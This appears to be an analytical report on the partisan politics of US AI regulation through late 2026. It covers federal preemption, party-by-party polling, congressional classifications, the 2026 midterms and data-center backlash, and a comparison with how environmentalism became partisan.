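The Senate vote count explains much of this change. Outside a budget bill, preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had only 53. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, concludes that preemption will therefore require a deal between the parties. Growing alarm about AI's abilities may also have mattered, but needing Democratic votes gave Republicans a reason to offer safety rules even if they weren't alarmed.

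### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July and will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the differences between state laws will persist, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, so preemption without safety rules has little chance. But they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

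## How voters and members of Congress have divided since 2024

In 2023 Republicans tended to be more worried about AI, while Democrats were more eager for the government to regulate it. Democrats are still more eager for regulation, but Republicans are no longer the more worried party, and on some questions Democrats now worry much more. Among members of Congress who have said much about AI, most Republicans are enthusiastic and most Democrats are critical. Two news organizations that tried to measure this division disagree about how deep it is.

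### Concern and trust

In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, according to Bishop. Two years earlier, the shares had been 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. In 2021, only 31% of Democrats had been more concerned than excited.

Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned in June 2025, but their levels of concern had been moving in opposite directions. That result alone can't show whether the parties were settling on a shared view or would continue in those directions and divide again.

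Trust in regulators divided the parties more clearly. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than the United States, while 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

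Under Biden, the gap was reversed. In an April 2023 Fox News poll, Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to express confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The questions were worded differently, but the change of president explains the reversal much better than any change in AI does.

### Support for AI development

A daily poll described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) shows roughly when the parties changed places. Since April 18, 2024, Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has paid 11 new people a day to say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". He converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days, rose until about April 2025, and then fell to 0.46 over the 30 days to the end of May 2026.

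Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed higher. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power in Washington. The timing fits, because Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Trump had not yet taken office, so people cannot have been reacting to his second-term AI policies. Pew's series also fits, since a Democrat was president throughout the years when Republicans were more concerned.

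Jones calls this a hypothesis and offers two others. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial, and Democrats may have liked it less as they came to associate it with Elon Musk. His statistical test shows only that support changed at different rates in the two parties, not that the election caused the difference. The exact month of the crossover is uncertain because there were only about 330 respondents a month, some of them independents. The respondents are volunteers from Prolific, an online platform, and fewer than 5% are 65 or older.

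Jones plans to continue until at least June 2027, which will partly test his hypothesis. If Democrats become keener on AI after their party takes over Congress in January, that would support it. But Trump will still be president, so very little may change if people judge power mainly by the presidency.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's gap was only one point. Anthropic had fought the Trump administration over military uses of its models, while other AI companies had grown closer to the president. Democrats may therefore be reacting to the companies' politics as well as their technology.

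In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. More Democrats than Republicans also expected AI to harm their careers and wages (40% to 32%). Axios suggests that age is part of the reason, because younger people lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs, but it can only be a small part. Forty-two percent of Generation Z expected harm, compared with 33% to 39% of older generations, so the parties would need very different age profiles to end up eight points apart.

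### Polls that still find agreement

Other pollsters have continued to find majorities of both parties on the same side. The most striking example comes from the University of Maryland, where researchers surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports support for these measures:

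| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Require AI that makes important decisions about people to pass a test before use | 84% | 81% |
| Let the government audit such AI and require fixes | 82% | 78% |
| Require companies to disclose how they trained it, if the government asks | 77% | 76% |
| Ban deepfakes in political ads | 83% | 78% |
| Work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% |

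Republican support for testing is surprisingly high. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, only 36% of Republicans wanted an agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs, and the Maryland questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, also compared AI testing to drug testing. Several differences between the surveys might explain the result. The Maryland questionnaire asked about a test, not an agency. Respondents were told that an independent third party might run the test, although the press release calls it a government test. The tests also covered decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment, and voters may find mistakes there easier to imagine than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

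People also read a briefing and ten arguments, five on each side, before they answered. Majorities found all ten convincing, which suggests that many respondents were inclined to agree with whatever they had just read. But one argument was that testing would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power", the kind of complaint that had weakened Republican support for government AI experts in the 2023 Vanderbilt poll. Seventy-three percent of Republicans found it convincing, and 84% of them supported testing anyway. No argument was attributed to a politician or a party, so the survey cannot show what would happen if Trump campaigned against the proposal.

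Independents were less supportive of testing than supporters of either party, with 63% in favor, which shows that they don't always fall between the two parties. They had also heard much less about AI.

Eichen and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found less agreement between the parties in April 2025. Sixty percent of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Support for strict regulation was a modest 12 points higher among Democrats, yet they describe the parties as "of one mind" on it. They found that party made no significant difference once they accounted for characteristics such as age, education and ideology. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes the disagreement that comes from Democrats being more liberal, which is still disagreement between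 the parties.

Some descriptions of the Annenberg survey from early 2026 also overstate the agreement between the parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure", yet it reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the survey, was more careful, saying that concern was bipartisan and that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

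In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll on government review of advanced models, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was only 12 points. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that the sample included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points. In January 2026, the institute's *New Polling* reported that 55% of voters in states with competitive Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Concern was well ahead in every party.

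Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. Those two answers describe very different policies, though. A senator who opposed every binding rule discussed in Congress since 2023 could still favor broad principles.

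### The fall of 2026

By the time of the midterm campaign, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI development. In a late-September AP-NORC survey of a random sample of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). No one seems to have asked voters exactly that question in 2023, but in June of that year YouGov found Republicans 10 points more likely than Democrats to support a six-month pause.

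AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities for AI should be. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to do so. The parties also agreed on protecting workers. They differed on economic growth and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans, and on environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

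In early October, Reuters and Ipsos found that most registered voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)). The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reports in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. A third of Republicans agreed that the administration did not take the risks seriously enough.

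Republicans approve of Trump's handling of AI policy much less than of his overall performance. *Trump and AI*, an unsigned one-page release, gives results from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Far fewer Democrats were unsure about his handling of AI policy, with 4% approving and 86% disapproving.

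Pollsters disagree about whether either party has gained an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September, says that Democrats have a "significant advantage" and that 64% of likely voters think the government needs to regulate AI. But in the AP-NORC poll a week later, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

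Polls on which party would handle AI better depend a good deal on the answers offered. When Fox News asked the question in April, 84% of Republicans named their own party. AP-NORC let people say that neither party could do a good job, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats chose their own. Evidently, many voters who pick a party when they have to don't have much confidence in it.

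### Why the polls disagree

The polls look less contradictory when they are grouped by what the question asked about.

| Subject | Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten humanity | 53% | 60% | Democrats +7 |
| Goals | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 73% | 80% | Democrats +7 |
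| Proposals | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Test AI that makes important decisions | 84% | 81% | Republicans +3 |
| Proposals | Fort Worth Star-Telegram, June 2026 | Review advanced models before release | 64% | 76% | Democrats +12 |
| Current policy | 商傳媒, October 2026 | Regulation should be stricter | 61% | 80% | Democrats +19 |
| Current policy | ScienceBlog, early 2026 | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% | Democrats +24 |
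| Current pace | Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | Democrats +22 |
| Trust | Bishop, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI | 54% | 36% | Republicans +18 |
| Trump | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Approve of his AI policy | 40% | 4% | Republicans +36 |

The partisan gaps are 12 points or less on questions about dangers, goals and specific proposals. They are around 20 points when people judge how things are going now, and wider when the question names the president. In the Annenberg survey, the gap reached 65 points when people compared how Kamala Harris and Trump would have handled AI. That was the smallest gap on any policy Annenberg asked about in this way, compared with 75 points on immigration.

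One reason may be that a question about current policy is partly a question about Trump. Republicans can tell a pollster that they support testing advanced models without criticizing anyone, but if they say the government has done too little, they are criticizing a Republican administration.

Another possible explanation is the dates of the polls, since several of the wider gaps are from 2026. Voters have probably moved further apart over time, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because in September 2026 Republicans and Democrats were still only seven points apart on safety and innovation and gave human control of AI similar importance.

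The partisan gap on regulation may not have widened much since 2023. That year, under a Democratic president, Pew found Democrats 16 points more likely than Republicans to worry that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots. Some of the gaps measured in 2025 and 2026 were larger than that, and others were smaller. The link between worry and support for regulation has changed more. In 2023 Republicans worried more about AI, but Democrats were more in favor of regulating it. By late 2026 Democrats led on both, so party had become a better guide to a voter's overall views on AI. This partisan sorting happened without Republican voters turning against regulation.

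Competition with China gives people a reason to accept a danger they believe in. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 77% told Fox that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Politico's September poll made people choose between safety and the American lead more directly than either of these questions. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.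 Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the lead over China first.

This may not be a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at one in ten can disagree about slowing down if only one of them expects China to build the same systems anyway.

### Members of Congress

In June 2026 NOTUS published the most detailed attempt to classify members of Congress by their views on AI. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, collected public statements and bills and found enough material to sort 256 senators and representatives as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (Her breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255.)

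| Classification | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Generally positive | Nearly 70% | Less than 15% |
| Generally critical | Less than 15% | Nearly 60% |

Among Republicans, Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better". Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue". But no Republican told Mathur that AI should not be regulated at all.

Mathur admits her method was subjective. She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her, and 48 gave her interviews or statements. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After their aides called to say "critical" was too simple, she moved them to "mixed". Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that the country might "have a revolution on our hands" if it didn't prepare for AI. After Mathur contacted him, he sent a statement that also praised AI's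 "tremendous innovation", and she reclassified him. Without these changes, close to 70% of Democrats would have been critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive.

Aides from only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that their member was *very* positive. Democrats were evidently less comfortable as critics of AI than Republicans were as supporters, even though AI threatens some union jobs and many AI executives have courted Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks campaign money from the industry affects members. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China, and most of those Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers, not hold back technology companies.

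Josh Hawley is the best-known Republican exception. The Take It Down Act of 2025 was also an exception to the partisan divide, with only two House members voting against it. Trump and his wife Melania supported the bill, so Republicans had a cue from him to favor regulation, and neither party had anything to gain by defending people who post intimate images without consent.

A larger problem is that the NOTUS categories combine different issues. A member who sponsored a bill for more safeguards would probably count as critical, and one who called for faster permits for AI infrastructure would probably count as positive, but a member could want both. If Republicans talk mostly about building data centers and Democrats talk mostly about safeguards, the two parties may appear more opposed than they are. NOTUS also left out a little over half of Congress, and members who have said almost nothing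 about AI are probably less committed to either side.

Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress separately on five AI subjects, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages are close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They differ widely only on data centers, where Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

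This is hard to reconcile with NOTUS, or with how members have voted in committee and on the floor in some states. But if Newsweek gave members with little record a score near the middle, those members would have pulled the two parties' averages closer together. Congress has also held few recorded votes on AI, so most scores must depend heavily on statements. NOTUS probably overstates the division by combining issues and leaving out members who have said little, and Newsweek may understate it by including them. Both support the narrower conclusion that Republicans in Congress are much keener than Democrats on building AI infrastructure.

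### What the midterms showed

Voters also heard more about data centers than about any other part of AI policy in the 2026 campaign. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers. Trump supported them, writing in August that communities should reject data centers only if they "want to end up being backwards and poor". Voters thus had clear cues from both parties, whereas leaders had sent weaker or less consistent signals on most other AI questions.

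Republicans in Congress were promoting data centers, but more Republican voters opposed new ones in their area than supported them. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 38% of Republicans were opposed and 28% in favor, compared with 57% and 17% of Democrats. By October, 43% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats wanted to limit data center construction, according to Reuters and Ipsos.

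On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an early count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham (not Lindsey Graham, who had argued for a licensing agency in 2023). Andrews's ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

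Observers disagree about how much AI affected the results of the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI played a role but did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

Hashim's view fits the evidence better. Newsweek emphasizes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. But most House Republicans may be boosters. If 70% were, as in the NOTUS classification, a random 15 would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. Newsweek also gives inconsistent figures for the Senate, equating "two of the five" defeated Republicans with 60%. The losing candidates also had to contend with Trump's unpopularity, the cost of living and accusations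 of corruption.

The ballot measures are better evidence of what people think about data centers, because voters could decide on them without choosing a party. More than 30 measures to restrict data centers passed, according to Hashim.

People object to data centers mostly because of electricity bills, water, noise and land, so none of this was a vote on catastrophic AI risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken about five months before the election. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both. Democrats can claim a mandate to limit data centers, but voters gave them no clear instructions about tests for frontier models.

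### Politicians, voters and catastrophic risk

Politicians seem to have divided by party more than voters have, mainly because of Republicans. In the NOTUS classification, Republicans are about 55 points more likely than Democrats to be positive about AI. No poll of voters has found a gap that large on a question about AI that didn't also mention a politician. The measures are not equivalent, and Newsweek's averages are a reason for caution. But the same pattern appeared in the California Assembly, where Republicans and Democrats were much further apart on SB 1047 than voters had been on regulation in national polls.

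The gap between politicians and their own voters is also wider among Republicans. Most voters in both parties want stricter rules. Most of the Democrats whom NOTUS classified are critical of AI, if sometimes nervously, but fewer than 15% of the Republicans are. Republican leaders have moved toward the industry faster than their supporters have, and have been able to do so partly because few of those supporters treat AI as a reason to change their vote.

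Americans have divided by party less over catastrophic risk than over AI in general. In the Maryland, Massachusetts and AP-NORC surveys, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about autonomous weapons, AI's threat to humanity and human control of AI. Overall concern has also changed little. In May 2023, 61% of adults agreed that AI posed risks to humanity. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters told Reuters and Ipsos they worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see such risks in 2023, and Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to see them in 2025. This suggests some movement by party, but different question wording could account for a shift of that size.

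Evidence from Congress is thinner. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to score every member's public statements on artificial general intelligence (AGI), existential risk and competition with China. One AI model searched for the statements and another scored them. The post concludes that awareness of AGI is "not partisan and not widespread", but warns that the method is noisy. The lack of a partisan divide is connected to the low awareness, because members cannot divide by party over a subject that most of them have never discussed. Still, equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which aims to manage catastrophic risk.

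If catastrophic risk becomes a party issue, the parties may disagree about China rather than about whether the danger exists. Trump's voters can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose slowing its development while China continues. Republicans and Democrats could then keep giving similar answers about extinction while disagreeing about almost everything the government might do to prevent it.

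## Whether the lack of party conflict sped up official action on AI risk

Officials took up the idea of catastrophic AI risk quickly in 2023. Arnold and Toner (2024) write in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that for decades only "a handful of bloggers, academics, and autodidacts" had taken it seriously. Senators were questioning Sam Altman about it less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, and before the year ended, the president had told developers to report on models that might evade human control. The parties had not yet taken sides, which helps explain why so many officials expressed concern so quickly but explains much less about what they did.

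### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Neither party had a position on AI risk, so politicians could say they were worried without contradicting their leaders.
2. Politicians in both parties listened to the experts who warned them, because nobody yet associated those experts with a party.
3. Expressing concern cost very little, so it spread fast.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht makes most of this argument in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of February 2025. In 2023, he writes, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates gave them good information and warnings about risk as a "package deal". Because the advocates were framing the issue "on a blank piece of paper", they could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in large technology companies.

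Leicht says this stopped working because AI safety came to be seen as Biden-era regulation and because politicians came to think they understood AI. The second change could have happened without any conflict between the parties, so some of the advantage he describes came from the issue being new rather than nonpartisan.

Jacobson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their study of state laws. They argue that a new issue temporarily makes cooperation easier because people have not yet settled what the problem is, who has a stake in it or which policy field it belongs to. They add that AI developers' lobbying was scattered at first and later became coordinated. Arnold and Toner saw the same pattern in Washington, where the sudden interest in AI may have surprised technology companies. They thought that by August 2024 the companies' lobbyists had arguably gained the advantage over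 the people who wanted regulation. A disorganized opposition makes quick action easier whether or not the issue is partisan.

### How well each step fits the cases

Senators' views on a licensing agency in May 2023 did not divide by party, as one would expect if they were free to say what they thought. Graham, a Republican, and Welch, a Democrat, both wanted one. Something similar happened when environmental regulation was new. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) cites research finding that younger and better-educated members of the 1971–72 Congress cast greener votes, just as younger and better-educated Americans held greener views. Karol suggests that members may be more likely to follow their own beliefs before an issue becomes tied to party coalitions.

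But some Republicans still dissented after their party set out its position in the 2024 platform. Hawley sponsored a bill to keep untested AI systems off the market, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium that Trump's allies wanted on state AI laws. A party position seems to make dissent harder without preventing it.

The lack of a party position also can't have been enough to start official action on AI risk. House members founded their AI caucus in 2017, when AI was no more partisan than in early 2023, yet few officials said anything about human extinction until ChatGPT appeared and well-known scientists began warning the public. After that, the lack of party conflict left officials free to respond quickly.

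There is decent evidence that politicians trusted experts. State legislators in both parties told Jacobson and colleagues that they would listen to academics about AI's ethical risks, and a computer science professor played a key role in Idaho's debate on bail algorithms. Leicht thinks this trust has weakened because anyone can now look up which side an expert took on SB 1047. However, experts can lose their authority without party conflict. A reader of his essay compared the AI debate to the one over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, when scientists used their standing as experts to campaign for a ban. Equally qualified scientists then questioned the ban, which weakened the proposal and the public's belief that scientists were objective.

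The claim that agreement committed the parties to little fits the cases best. Arnold and Toner thought the dozens of stalled AI bills suggested that members of Congress were "more eager to look active on AI than to actually legislate". Agreement broke down when a proposal, such as Hawley's liability bill, would have imposed real costs. But this claim also weakens the larger argument, because agreement of this kind can spread concern very quickly without producing any rules.

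### Who acted quickly

The table shows how long various official actions took, counting from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and who had to agree to them.

| Action | Months after ChatGPT (rounded) | Binding on frontier developers? | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Senate hearing with Altman | 6 | No | Leaders of a subcommittee |
| Voluntary commitments | 8 | No | The White House and the companies |
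| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | 9 | No, only principles for a bill | Two senators |
| Biden's executive order | 11 | Yes, they had to report | The president |
| Britain's AI safety summit | 11 | No | The prime minister and his guests |
| California's SB 53 | 34 | Yes, they had to disclose | California Democrats |
| Federal safety law for frontier AI | None after 48 | – | Both parties in Congress |

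Agreement between the parties does not seem to have been the main cause of speed. If it had been, Congress should have acted quickly, since members of both parties worked together most there. Instead, the quick actions were those that one leader or a few people could take alone. Biden's order, the only quick action in the table that bound developers, didn't need any Republican votes.

Shared concern about AI was not enough to get laws through Congress, because its leaders also had to choose AI bills over other bills they could have put to a vote. Few voters treated AI as a priority, so leaders had little reason to do this, and few had anything to lose by letting an AI bill lapse. AI's low priority among voters also helped produce the agreement between the parties, since few politicians had anything to gain by attacking a colleague's AI proposal.

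Officials, however, were paying a great deal of attention to AI. They probably acted quickly in 2023 because ChatGPT alarmed them before most voters cared enough about the issue for the parties to compete over it.

Britain is a useful comparison because its government at the time was conservative. Leicht considers winning over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak the most notable early success of AI safety advocates, who met him repeatedly. Sunak's government founded an AI Safety Institute, which other countries copied, and held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When Labour took power in 2024, it seemed to keep most of these commitments, Leicht wrote that December. So a right-wing party could adopt the cause and its rival could continue it. But this is weak evidence that party agreement produces speed, because a British prime minister with a majority in Parliament needs the opposition's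 help even less than an American president does. Sunak's measures were also easy to adopt, since neither the institute nor the summit required companies to do anything.

### Secret Congress

The "Secret Congress" theory offers another reason why quiet issues might do well. Simon Bazelon and Matt Yglesias proposed it in 2021 on the blog Slow Boring. They noticed that Congress kept passing substantial laws with votes from both parties while the press described it as deadlocked. They argue that Congress cooperates on such bills because few people are watching. Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in beauty products and tougher rules on shell companies.

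Bazelon and Yglesias argue that when a well-known bill passes with votes from both parties, the president gets credit, which hurts the other party's candidates in elections. A member of that party who helped pass the bill may also face a primary challenge for giving the president a win. If hardly anyone has heard of the bill, members can vote for it and claim credit at home without either risk. Bazelon and Yglesias cite research by the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that a president who champions an issue tends to drive the parties in Congress further apart on it.

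Lee's finding gives some support to the complaint that Biden politicized AI safety by acting alone. AI safety advocates also disagreed about this in an exchange about *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One participant said that Biden's order tended to make it harder to pass the further policies it needed. Another replied that the order had made companies' safety evaluations more visible and brought the regulation of training into mainstream debate. The parties in Congress still cooperated a good deal in 2024, so any damage was slow to appear.

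A serious problem with the theory is that it may reverse cause and effect. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* points out that bills may attract little attention because nobody objects to them. A law to repair water pipes would probably have passed even if every newspaper had covered it. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act received heavy coverage in 2021 and still won votes from both parties in the Senate.

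Research on Congress supports parts of the theory. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on all the laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws are nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. This shows that cooperation is normal for bills that become law, but not that obscurity causes it. John Lovett's work, summarized by the Niskanen Center, comes closer to testing the mechanism. He finds that media coverage gets more rank-and-file members involved in a bill, which brings more coverage and makes it harder for leaders to pass the bill.

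Some AI bills fit the theory better than others. The moratorium on state AI laws fits well, because it passed the House inside a huge budget bill and failed as opposition became public. But the Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously and became law with the president and first lady promoting it. The bill on extreme AI risks that Romney's group introduced in December 2024 got much less attention and never came to a vote.

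Leicht's version of the theory explains these results better. He thinks quiet cooperation works only for policies that require little money and carry little political risk, because otherwise one party has a reason to publicize the policy and attack it. Unlike licensing the country's most valuable companies, punishing people who post intimate images without consent carried little political risk.

### Whether advocates moved too early

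Leicht also thinks that advocates misused the opportunity they had in 2023 by pushing for binding rules too soon. One reason he gives is that companies have to do the paperwork immediately, while the benefit, a disaster averted years later, is one no voter will notice. He also says that some advocates gave officials an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make biological weapons, and lost credibility when the first tests found only limited dangers. He would have preferred them to wait for smaller accidents to make the case for rules.

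Leicht accepts that this advice is wrong if 2023 was "the only shot". In that case, advocates should arguably have pushed harder. Much depends on whether AI's dangers grow gradually, with visible accidents along the way, or arrive suddenly. In December 2024 Leicht expected them to grow gradually, but a few months later he warned that the first AI safety accident might be catastrophic, so waiting for a wake-up call was not "a very compelling strategy". That possibility is a good reason to try early, even if it does some political damage.

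In 2026, Trump set up government testing in response to AI models' ability to find software vulnerabilities, and members of both parties sponsored the FRONTIER Act. So far this supports Leicht's belief that advocates would get another chance. But what they did with their first chance left them better placed to use the second. The AI Safety Institute, under its new name, was already testing models, and the failure of SB 1047 had led to a milder law in California.

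His advice about the states looks worse in hindsight. In early 2025 he warned advocates against "politically poisoned wins", including state AI bills, because opponents would blame the whole movement for any flaws in them. He also doubted that state laws could do much about the most important risks. Since then, state laws on frontier AI have given Congress a reason to act, because supporters of preemption have offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding the state laws.

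Leicht was also skeptical of advocates who hoped to win over Republicans by talking about "AI security" instead of "AI safety". He thought officials would recognize the same proposals under a new name, and that advocates would have to change what they were asking for. He has mostly been right. Trump's June 2026 order treats frontier AI as a security problem, but it covers only cyberattacks, and participation is voluntary for companies.

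### How environmentalism became partisan

Environmentalism shows what can happen when a popular cause becomes attached to one party. Jeffrey Heninger studied it for AI Impacts, partly for its lessons for AI safety. The first part of his account, *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, uses polls to trace the change. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. That gap had closed by the end of the 1980s, when large majorities of both parties wanted more spending. Republican support then fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same. On similar Gallup questions, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

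The environment is a less partisan issue in other rich countries. In 2021, Pew asked people in 17 of these countries, including the United States, about changing their lives to reduce climate change. Seven countries had no significant gap between left and right, and the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but little division over the environment. Heninger concludes that neither a general rise in partisanship nor something inherent in environmentalism can fully explain why the issue became partisan in the United States.

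He blames particular choices instead. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his argument, environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with Democrats, especially Al Gore, in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. Democrats then made proposals that were easy to attack. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to tax energy, with exemptions for favored industries. In 1997 it negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with terms the Senate had already rejected unanimously. Fossil fuel companies, which had begun to organize against climate policy in 1989, found allies among conservative think tanks and Republican politicians.

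Heninger finds that partisanship did little to help environmentalists. Overall public support did not rise, and Congress passed fewer major environmental laws after the 1980s than before. He counted major amendments as well as new laws, which partly answers the objection that Congress needed to create the basic rules only once. Presidents also began to reverse each other's policies. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it and Biden rejoined it, much as Trump canceled Biden's order on AI.

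At least one large exception shows that a single party can do a lot when it has the votes, though the other party can then undo it. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the biggest climate spending law in American history, without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans cut back much of its support for clean energy, in the same budget act that had briefly contained the moratorium on state AI laws.

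### Criticism of Heninger's method

Heninger's claim about choices is harder to defend than his polling evidence. One critic, who reviewed the full study as if for an academic conference and would have rejected it, objected that Heninger argues by elimination, discarding other explanations and concluding that his own must be right. The critic found hardly any evidence that environmentalists could have won over conservative think tanks, or that a Republican equivalent of Gore was available. Perhaps conflict was inevitable once climate policy threatened the profits of companies powerful enough to get one party's support.

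Karol's data on Congress support part of this criticism. He used ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress mainly on their votes. Democrats had modestly higher average scores from the start, in 1969 and 1970, but both parties had many dissenters. The gap then widened gradually. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Growing Partisan Divide on the Environment*, Karol found no event that sharply shifted positions from one Congress to the next. He considers Ronald Reagan the key figure in dividing the parties on the environment, while Heninger describes Reagan's Republicans as still open to environmental policy.

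Both descriptions are partly true. Reagan told opponents of federal land rules to "count me in as a rebel", but he also backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that the Senate approved unanimously. Heninger's strongest evidence is about voters, who agreed more in the late 1980s than in the 1970s, while Karol's is about politicians, who were already moving apart. Politicians have also divided more than voters on AI.

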